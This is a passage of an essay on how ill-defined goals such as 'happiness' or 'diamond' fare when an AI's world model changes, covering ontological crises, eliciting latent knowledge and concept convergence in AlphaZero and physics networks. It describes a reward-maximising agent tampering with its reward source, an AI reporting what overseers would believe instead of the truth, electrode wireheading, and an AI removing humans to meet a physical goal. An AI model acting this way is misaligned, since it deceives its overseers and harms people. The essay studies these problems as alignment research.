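Brain research gives this idea some support. According to *The Experience of Pleasure*, a single functional circuit seems to be involved in the pleasures of food, sex, drugs, company and music. This is not decisive, since different kinds of pleasure could depend on the same circuit.

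If Kagan's comparison is right, "maximise pleasure" is a meaningful instruction, though a machine might carry it out by giving everyone the same intense experience indefinitely. If the comparison is wrong, there may be no fact about whether an evening of jokes contains more pleasure than an evening in the bath. The machine could still make the bath more pleasant by keeping it warm, but to choose between the bath and the jokes it would need a way to weigh one kind of pleasure against the other, which the instruction doesn't provide.

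### The experience machine and the electrodes

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know she was in the tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we are doing those things and are that person.

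Part of this reluctance may be attachment to the life we already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for a real life, about which they were told nothing more. Roughly half wanted to stay. Many still preferred reality, so the result weakens Nozick's argument without refuting it.

Nozick asked what is worth having, not what "happy" means. Judging by Haybron's survey about the deluded man, most people would probably call the woman in the tank happy but deny that her life was going well.

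The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a cruder example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goal is to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Whether this achieves the goal depends on which candidate we choose and on what the electrodes do:

| Candidate | Experience machine | Electrodes that cause liking | Electrodes that cause only wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
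| Pleasure | Achieved | Achieved | Not achieved |
| Life satisfaction | Achieved, through false beliefs | Only if the person still judges her life and approves of it | Unlikely |
| Emotional condition | Achieved, if the experiences leave her calm and cheerful | Perhaps, if the current also brings calm and confidence | Not achieved |
| A life that goes well | Only if experience is all that matters | Only if pleasure is all that matters | Not achieved |

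If "happiness" means pleasure, an AI asked to make us happy does exactly that when it stimulates the right hotspots in our brains. Friendship, rest and satisfying work usually improve a person's mood, her opinion of her life and the life itself, so people who pursue happiness in these ways seldom have to say which they want. An electrode can produce pleasure without improving any of these, and that result horrifies us because we expected them as well.

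### Splitting the concept or leaving it alone

One could conclude that "happiness" is indeterminate, as Field thought Newton's "mass" was. If a woman is cheerful, calm, satisfied and thriving, "she is happy" is true whichever candidate meaning we choose. The same sentence about the woman in Nozick's tank is true on some candidate meanings and false on others. The natural remedy is to split the concept, which researchers have partly done. In 1984 the psychologist Ed Diener recommended the term "subjective well-being" because "happiness" was too ambiguous, and the work on income progressed by separating mood from life satisfaction, and misery from degrees of contentment.

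One could also conclude that "happiness" names a loose cluster of good things that usually occur together, and that nobody ever needed the word to be exact. If a man asks his sister whether she is happy in her new job, he is asking about several things at once. She can answer that the work is exhausting but she is glad she took it, and he doesn't need her to combine these into one overall rating. *Conceptions of Happiness and Unhappiness among Italian Psychology Undergraduates* accepts that the concept has fuzzy boundaries but argues against dropping the word. People would still use the concept, but without one of their most common words for an emotion. Scientists can also adopt an exact definition for their own work without correcting anyone else's usage. Phillips and colleagues make this point by comparing them to economists, who have their own technical concept of preference.

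The second conclusion seems right about the man and his sister, and the first about the council. The concept is undermined only for people who have to rank outcomes when the candidates give different rankings. Such cases are fairly unusual now, but a powerful machine told to maximise happiness would probably produce many of them, because the easiest way to get a lot of one candidate may be to ignore the others.

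Splitting the concept would also help less here than it did with mass. Once physicists had distinguished rest mass from relativistic mass, they could calculate everything they wanted to know about a moving body, whichever of the two they called "mass". The council already has separate figures for mood and life satisfaction, but it still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. A superintelligence could help by describing in detail what life under each policy would be like. That might make the choice easier for residents, but they would still be deciding what they want rather than discovering what "happiness" had meant.

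## An artificial agent whose goal loses its definition

The council could put its choice to a vote, but a machine that has to act without asking anyone needs its goal in a more exact form. Researchers usually imagine the goal as a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The machine predicts what each action would lead to and chooses the action with the highest expected number.

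But a machine can apply such a rule only to the world as its model describes it. Researchers call the set of entities and states in an agent's model its ontology. A chess program's ontology consists of positions on a board, and its programmer can write the goal as 1 for every position in which the opponent is in checkmate and 0 for the rest. The rules of chess are fixed, so the program never has to replace this ontology. An agent that learns about the physical world, however, may replace its model with a better one that doesn't contain the things the rule mentions. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Until the agent resolves it, it can't plan, because it has no way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

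Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects, people and pets. A prankster then "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. When it receives particles instead, it returns an error and the robot crashes.

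The house contains as many coins as before, and nothing is wrong with the concept of a coin. A person who learns that coins consist of particles keeps picking them up. So a discovery that only corrects a concept for us can leave a machine's goal undefined if its programmers gave it no way to connect the old description with the new one.

### Are physical quantities safe?

Some goals would cause problems even with a good connection. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that souls do not exist. If the number of saved souls is zero whatever the AI does, all its actions are equally good by that goal. If it still allows a one-in-a-billion chance that souls exist, it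 will make every choice as if they did, because only then do its actions affect its goal.

Tegmark thinks the same could happen to almost any goal we might now choose, such as making human life as meaningful as possible. He notes that words like "good", "meaningful" and "happy" come from evolution, so nothing guarantees that a superintelligence could define them rigorously. That is true but proves little, since evolution also shaped our ability to recognise water. His better argument is that a complete measure of goodness would have to rate every possible arrangement of the universe's particles. Most of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and it is unsettled how our concept of goodness applies to them.

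He concludes that we can now guarantee a programmed goal will stay well defined only if it is stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He finds this alarming, because humans are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem that we know of. An AI with such a goal could probably achieve it more fully by getting rid of us.

An example early in de Blanc's paper poses a difficulty for the guarantee. A machine that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It is now unclear how the machine should evaluate a state.

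Physicists were able to keep the concept of temperature in quantum theory by defining it by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, which doesn't require atoms that move in definite ways. For the air in a room, this agrees with the older measure, the average energy of the molecules' motion. But the two differ at very low temperatures, because in quantum theory some motion remains even at absolute zero. Helium stays liquid at ordinary pressure however much we cool it, because its atoms move too much to form a solid. A machine that had to control the temperature of very cold helium would have to choose between the two quantities, much as physicists did with mass.

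Tegmark could reply that energy and entropy are on his list and that temperature survived because physicists could define it from them. But he reaches his conclusion with "quantum effects aside", and a quantum field need not contain a definite number of particles to arrange. Physicists have also abandoned physical quantities before. In 1789 a programmer looking for a purely physical goal could have chosen the amount of caloric in a room, since Lavoisier listed caloric among the elements. Goals stated in today's physical quantities will probably stay defined, but we could guarantee this only if we knew that physicists had finished revising those quantities.

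One could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximises the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc objects that we build machines to change the world, and that a reward signal only stands in for those changes. An agent that maximises only the signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

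### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function U from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. This requires a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀. Because a new state may have no single counterpart, φ gives a probability for each old state. The new state's value is the average of the values U gave the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

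He considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to some state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another matrix, A, contains the probability of each observation in each state. The two models are connected only by having the same possible actions and observations, because the method does not use the names of the states.

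If the models describe the same reality, each should be able to do the other's work. To predict what action x will lead to in the new model, we could translate the current state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result, and translate that back. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. He looks for the pair of maps that makes such roundabout predictions as accurate as possible, in both directions and for both movements and observations. That means minimising

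Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D(P‖Q) measures how badly Q approximates P. For two probability distributions it is the sum of p log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for two matrices de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. It is zero when the two match exactly. (The formula printed in his paper has an extra matrix in each of the terms with A, so that the matrices can't be multiplied. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

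He tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes to have four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| Old square | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
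|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how a new square translates into old ones. The new middle square, for example, counts as about half old square 2 and half old square 3. Each row translates the goal of standing on one old square. The original goal gave old square 4 the value 1 and the others 0, so its translation is the bottom row. The agent should therefore stand on new square 5, at the right end, as we would expect.

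Suppose instead that the goal had been to stand on the third square. Its translation is the third row: 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0. The agent would walk to the fourth square and treat the middle one as about half as good. In a corridor of four squares, the third from the left is also the second from the right. In a corridor of five, these are different squares, and nothing in the original goal determines which one mattered. The method gives the highest value to the second from the right, without any evidence about what the programmer wanted. If he picked the third square because there is a power socket there, two steps from the left-hand door, the agent will wait in the wrong place.

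The value 0.496 is also odd. The agent knows exactly where it is when it stands on the middle square. The number measures how well that square matches an old description, but the agent would treat standing there like a gamble with a 49.6 per cent chance of success.

Goals that depend only on what the agent can observe translate much better. "Stay off both ends" becomes 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0, which is right apart from rounding.

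De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true if we start with the old model, where each of the two inner squares comes back as itself with a weight of about 0.85. But the middle square in the new model comes back as itself with a weight of only 0.276, less than its weight for the second square (0.360) or the fourth (0.355), because the old model's four states can't distinguish all five of the new model's. Predictions made through the old model are also less accurate. One step to the right from the middle square leads to the fourth, but the prediction gives the fourth square a probability of only 36 per cent and the end of the corridor about 50 per cent.

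De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also has a fault that doesn't show up in the corridor example. The entries in each column of φ add up to 1, so the method must treat every new state as some mixture of old ones, and it can never show that a goal was about nothing. In the terms used here, it treats every concept as corrected, even an empty one. Suppose the soul-saving AI's old model explained kindness and churchgoing by the condition of people's souls. The best match for a world full of kind churchgoers might then be an old state full of saved souls, and the AI would go on filling churches.

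### Diamonds made of the wrong carbon

*Ontology identification*, an article from Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, asks how we could program an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precisely defined, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power.

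AIXI can't pursue this goal because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. One of these programs might contain a perfect simulation of every atom on Earth, but there is no general way to look inside a program and count the diamonds. Giving AIXI the goal of seeing diamonds through its camera wouldn't help, because it could put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

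The article therefore describes a variant that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, as physicists might have done before they knew about nuclei. The programmers can now count diamonds in every hypothesis. But the agent is in our universe, where experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. It can't consider the true explanation, so it settles on the simplest one it can consider, a giant computer built of indivisible atoms that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer and has no interest in our diamonds, because it takes them to be part of the simulation.

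The sensible response would have been to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to go on making diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says there is no known formula for it. Even here, the step isn't purely technical. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Before the agent knew about neutrons, it had no view about whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the parts people have but lack others, such as the ability to use recursive language. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts would commit us to a decision about how much chimpanzees matter.

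The machine could ask its programmers about such cases, but it may be unable to identify them if its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms.

The agent could have this problem without discovering new physics. A realistic machine would think about wings when it designed an aeroplane and about atoms only when it did chemistry. It might lose track of diamonds just by finding a more efficient way to represent them. Learning the goal from examples doesn't obviously help either. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discusses systems that would learn what to value from labelled data. They would still have to connect the labels with something in their model, and a new model might break that connection.

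### Rescuing a value

*Rescuing the utility function*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends that an agent keep its goal in some form by default when the goal's terms no longer fit its model of the world. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because physics contains only particles and no warmth, or they could conclude that valuable things can have parts and that they still have warmth whenever the particles in their bathwater move fast enough. Yudkowsky's rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should start by feeling about Y as we felt about X.

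He presents this as advice about what to value and admits that logic doesn't require it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent and has no wish to care about it again, but an agent that values the motion of particles is also consistent. A confused person could become either, and wanting to be consistent gives them no reason to prefer one. The rule appeals to people who are still confused and would prefer not to end up valuing nothing. That seems to be enough for people, who generally feel the appeal, but a machine may have no feelings to appeal to.

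In *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that discussions of these crises usually use examples where it is fairly obvious what humans would want. Warmth is such an example, but Yudkowsky also considers harder ones. If people had valued the "heat" of a fire and the "heat" of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether to value both or change how they felt about one.

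Other beliefs may need a different treatment. Suppose people thought that heat was caloric and that caloric made warmth good. If they then learned that caloric didn't exist, they should go back to the feelings about warmth that they had before they adopted the theory. It would be silly to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that instead. Yudkowsky suggests the same for someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands and then stops believing in God. She can return to her earlier sense that some things are right and connect it with the world as she now understands it, without looking for a substitute god.

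This is good advice for someone who wants to save souls, because she probably cared about other people before she had any theory of the afterlife, and she can go on caring about them. Tegmark's AI has no earlier concern to return to, because its programmers gave it only the instruction about souls and not the concern for others that led them to choose it. The AI would have to find out what they cared about, which is much harder than counting souls.

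Dai doubts that people have solved the problem themselves. In everyday life, he suggests, we divide the world into ourselves, other people and dumb matter. In this model, pain is a kind of label attached to a person, and nothing in physics corresponds to the label in any simple way. We keep the everyday model and use physics for particular tasks, such as building a bridge, without ever having translated our values into physics. Dai calls this "rather clever", because we don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. A robot that had kept its list of household objects alongside the new physics could also have gone on collecting coins.

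The arrangement works as long as the everyday categories fit the things we meet. Dai thinks it might fail if people could make a million copies of themselves or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. He also thinks nihilism gets too little credit on LessWrong, the online forum where he posted this. Our everyday model evolved with little pressure to be consistent, so there may be no principled way to translate our values into a better one. He doesn't count loss of faith as a severe crisis, since a model containing only people and matter is the old model with the number of gods reduced to zero. That may be right about the model, but the effect on a person's goals depends on how many of them involved God. One commenter on his post usefully distinguished things that aren't fundamental, such as coins, from things that aren't real, such as souls, and thought that discovering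 something isn't real was far harder to deal with.

### Caring about ghosts

An AI whose only goal is to help a particular person get what she wants still has to know what her wants are about. John Wentworth (2020) examines this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. Most people want others, including strangers they will never meet, to be happy and not just to seem happy. An AI that showed someone pictures of possible worlds and asked her to rank them could badly misunderstand what she wants. If she ranked a world low because its pictures showed a mass grave, the AI might learn only that she prefers massacres to go unreported.

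So the AI should go by what is really happening, not by her impression of it. But this is hard to apply if she cares about the happiness of ghosts, because ghosts don't exist and she wants their actual happiness, not just her own belief in it.

Wentworth explains the problem using latent variables, the things in a model that we infer rather than observe directly. We infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from the light that reaches our eyes, and our values concern these inferred things. An AI that uses our model of the world will make our mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the things we care about may not appear in it. An AI guarding the forbidden rectangle of Sotala's creatures would be in the same position, because the rectangle had no clear meaning in three dimensions.

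Wentworth thinks some of the things we infer are unlike ghosts. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so anyone who studies one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this, so it should be possible to translate "tree" into the alien's terms. Wentworth later developed this hope into a theory of what he calls natural latents.

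The AI might do nothing for ghosts, and the person would lose little. But suppose a man keeps his promises because he believes his ancestors' ghosts suffer when he breaks them. If the AI discards everything that depends on ghosts, it will conclude that he doesn't care about promises. After thinking about it, he might instead decide that promises mattered to him all along.

Abram Demski, another researcher, replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. People have often found out that something they valued wasn't part of the real world, and they have opinions about good and bad ways to adjust. He wants an AI to learn which ways of dealing with such discoveries we would endorse on reflection. This improves on de Blanc's method, which uses only the structure of the two models, and it could give the right answer about both souls and diamonds. It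 works less well when our considered opinion depends on how we formed it, as the islanders' use of "bird" depended on where they first saw the bomber. An AI that chose which facts to tell us first could then influence the answer it was supposed to learn.

### Is the diamond still there?

A machine and a person may describe the world differently even when the person's concepts are sound. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

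To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the thief put up a screen, so people could try asking it whether the diamond is still there. They could train it to answer in simple cases, where they can check the answers themselves, and hope that it continues to answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways the AI might learn to answer. A direct translator finds the part of the AI's own model that corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it. For example, if the model records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that. In the simple cases people are always right, so both methods give the same answers and score equally in training. With the screen in place, the direct translator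 answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Penalising complicated answering methods favours the translator only while it is simpler than the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The further the AI's concepts are from ours, the more complicated the translation becomes, while the simulator stays the same size. If the AI represents the world in terms of fields, the translator needs a long chain of definitions to get from fields to "diamond". At some point the simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours it over the translator's truthful answers.

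*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. De Blanc had the same aim, but his program could read both models, which had nine states in total. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy models in which people wouldn't recognise any concepts than about a mismatch between everyday objects and fundamental physics, which they don't expect to be typical.

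A superintelligence with such a model could leave us unable to use a perfectly good concept. We would know what "The diamond is in the vault" meant, and it would still be true or false, but we couldn't tell whether the machine's answer described where the diamond was or only what we would believe about it.

### Machines that learn from language

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and then gets further training to follow instructions. Nobody writes a utility function for it. Dai's robot failed because it had only one description of a coin. A language model is unlikely to fail in this way, because it has learned from the writing of jewellers, chemists and physicists, and from many texts that explain how their descriptions fit together. If we ask it to keep a room warm, quantum theory won't stop it from understanding the request, because it can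 connect warmth to the theory much as a physicist would.

Such an agent may still have something like a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes described in sentences, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models more closely. People can still understand a sentence about saving souls after they stop believing in souls, so a model could go on preferring that sentence to others. The preference would still be well defined, but no action could satisfy it.

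Developers can also state a system's goals in ordinary words and leave the words undefined. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that by words such as "good" it means whatever people normally mean by them, and it allows that ethics may turn out to be indeterminate or confused. Unlike the instruction about souls, this doesn't tie the goal to one theory. If a concept only needs correcting, a system that understands ordinary usage can probably correct it as we would. If the concept is indeterminate, ordinary usage won't settle what the system should do. The system could tell the council that shorter hours would improve people's mood and training would make them more satisfied, but it would still need someone to choose between the two.

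In 2021, Christiano and colleagues worried that language models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. They noted that some of the computations inside these models were recognisable but many were not. As the models improved, it would be increasingly unclear whether they were using words to explain their own beliefs or only to predict what a person would say. Training on human text teaches a system to use "diamond" as we do, but a system that only simulated a human would use the word the same way. We would have to look inside the system to find out whether anything in its own model of the world keeps track of diamonds, because its answers might be the same either way.

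## Whether machines form the same concepts as people

Searching inside a machine for the part that represents diamonds will help only if such a part exists. That depends on whether minds that learn about the same world group things in similar ways. If they do, a superintelligence is less likely to discard our concepts, and we have a better chance of understanding its answers.

Machines may have concepts we lack, they may lack concepts we have, and our own concepts may be defective. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. Most jewellers lack the chemist's concept of a covalent bond, but that doesn't make their concept of a ring defective. Similarly, mortgages exist even though dogs have no concept of them.

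### When one mind's concepts must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) turns Wentworth's hope about trees and aliens into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different latent variables to explain them. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variables, whatever they are, determine the value of hers.

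Temperature is one of their examples. Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in the two regions, and let Λ be the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning the state of one region tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
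- Redundancy: we can recover Λ from either region alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions, but other variables meet only one. A complete record of every molecule in the container satisfies mediation, but nobody could recover it from one region. We can recover the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of its frame in a photograph, but the colour doesn't account for everything the patches have in common, such as the lighting.

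According to the theorem, if Alice's variable meets both conditions, its value follows from any latent variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. She can read the temperature from either region, so the two regions share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything the regions share and must therefore contain the temperature, even if he has never thought of it as temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either the left-hand or the right-hand region as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's variable to follow from his in both cases, she must be able to recover it from each region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

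If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often in the first, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a complete toss-up. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can identify that side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

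This is a good reason to doubt that a machine which predicts the world as well as we do would lack our concept of temperature. Machines may still have concepts we lack, because the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variables determine Alice's, and he may have many others that she can't express. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated calculating her variables from his may be, so it doesn't make a direct translator for the diamond in the vault any easier to build.

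The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the system into parts and on what to predict about them. For slow bodies, a Newtonian and a modern physicist nearly agree, and rest mass and relativistic mass determine each other. For fast particles, the two physicists disagree, and the theorem doesn't apply. So a concept can translate almost perfectly in familiar conditions and still be indeterminate outside them.

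Natural latents don't always exist, either. In a system with two parts, an exact one exists only if some function of the first part always equals some function of the second, and the parts are otherwise independent. Happiness probably fails this test if the two parts are a person's mood and her satisfaction with her life. The council's training scheme would lower one and raise the other, so no single measure of how happy the policy makes people could be worked out both from mood alone and from satisfaction alone. A superintelligence might predict both perfectly without having a single quantity that corresponds to our word. Existence and truth don't fit the framework at all, because Alice doesn't infer them from the parts of a system but needs logic before she can infer anything.

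Wentworth and Lorell add some evidence that minds converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its likely meanings before they heard it. But babies have much the same kind of brain as the people who teach them to talk, and a superintelligence need not have that kind of brain.

### Chess concepts from a machine that taught itself

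AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted the values of many human chess concepts from the activity inside the program's network.

A network doesn't necessarily use everything that we can read from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this by shifting AlphaZero's internal state in the direction that represented a known strategic concept. For the concepts they had located most accurately, AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles that required them. So AlphaZero has some of our chess concepts and acts on them. The rules of chess help to explain why. A player loses when the king has no escape, so any strong player, human or not, has to notice when a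 king is exposed. We have less reason to expect machines to share concepts that matter to us because of what humans are like.

Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in the network's internal space along which the preferred sequence scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For plans meant to avoid something, they looked for a direction along which the preferred sequence scored lower. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of clearly different strength chose different moves.

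This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues narrowed down with two tests. The first test was whether a candidate could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the candidate, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second test was whether a candidate was new. In one of the network's later layers, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and the same number of positions from human games varied in 7,857. The researchers kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

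The test for novelty is weaker than it sounds because it detects only what is missing from people's games. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

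| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each test contained only 12 to 16 puzzles, so each player gave between one and five more correct answers. No other grandmasters studied randomly chosen AlphaZero games for comparison, so the four may have learned particular concepts, or they may have learned that AlphaZero's answer is usually the move that looks wrong. The experiment on the earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and random positions helped much less than the chosen ones.

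One concept the grandmasters had to learn used the old idea of provoking a weakness. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to the natural square. Because the pawn had moved, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, with the black king exposed. The same grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and in two of four afterwards. A grandmaster didn't learn another concept, about valuing space above material, and found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle beforehand but missed it in a similar one afterwards.

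The bishop manoeuvre may be a new concept or a new use of old ones, and Schut and colleagues deliberately count both as superhuman knowledge. They link it to the familiar concepts of space and recapture, and the grandmaster describes it in ordinary chess terms. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they say that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. This difficulty is some evidence of a concept we lack, though people also find it hard to label a style of painting that they recognise at once.

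The experiment gives no reason to think that human chess concepts are defective. AlphaZero puts less weight than people do on keeping its king safe and its pieces on the board, but it must still represent kings and pieces to play. If people overrate king safety, they have a false belief about how much it matters, and they can correct it. But people may be right to value it highly in their own games, because a player who is short of time and might miss something has good reason to prefer a safe position.

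AlphaZero may in turn lack a concept that people need, that of a position that is hard for a person to handle. Human players often complicate a drawn position in the hope that their opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself and looks for the best move against perfect play, so it has little need for this concept.

### Networks that learn physics

People wrote the rules of chess but not the laws of nature, so it is harder to say whether machines would find the same laws as we did. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network on the same physics data, varying only the random starting values. For each physical system, such as a pendulum or a weight on a spring, a network learned one function of position and velocity. It also learned a rule, common to all the systems, for calculating acceleration from that function.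 The rule could combine any of 172 terms.

Physicists have two standard theories of this form. The Hamiltonian theory starts from total energy (kinetic plus potential). The Lagrangian theory starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy. In ordinary mechanics, both make the same predictions.

Fu and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on the same system. They found that the main patterns of activity in the networks were strongly correlated, and concluded that two AI scientists do agree. But they report in an appendix that, for the simple systems, this pattern corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. They had trained every network to output that acceleration, so successful networks would agree on it whatever concepts they used.

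The functions the networks learned are better evidence. More than 90 per cent of the networks trained only on the spring or the pendulum combined the two kinds of energy with the same sign, as in the Hamiltonian theory. As training added planets and then objects moving close to the speed of light, most switched to opposite signs, as in the Lagrangian theory. Fu and colleagues admit that this isn't very surprising, since they described every system in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian theory and prevent the Hamiltonian one from fitting well.

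The networks also couldn't have found a radically different physics, because people had chosen the 172 terms. The experiment therefore can't show whether machines have concepts we lack. It does suggest that learning about more systems makes a theory simpler. One network relied on 20 terms to describe the spring when trained on the spring alone, but on only 6 after training on four systems.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented as a list of the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The network had 109 million parameters and no built-in physics. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

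The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, but he didn't have Newton's theory, which explains them by a force that depends on mass and distance. To see whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then looked for a formula that would reproduce its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five didn't include distance. When a comparison model was given the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, its answers fitted Newton's law every time.

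The test put the network at some disadvantage. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so a list of positions contains little information about that mass, which is needed to calculate the force. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing from three of the formulas, since the network could have calculated distance from the positions.

This is compatible with the theorem about natural latents, although the two appear to conflict. A planet's position and velocity at some moment, together with the strength of its sun's pull, seem to be a natural latent connecting its past path with its future one. We can recover them from either path, and once we know them, also knowing the past path wouldn't help us predict the future one. Any network that predicts the orbit must therefore contain enough information to determine them. But a list of past positions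 also contains enough information, so the network could satisfy the theorem just by storing that list, without having anything we would call a concept of velocity or force.

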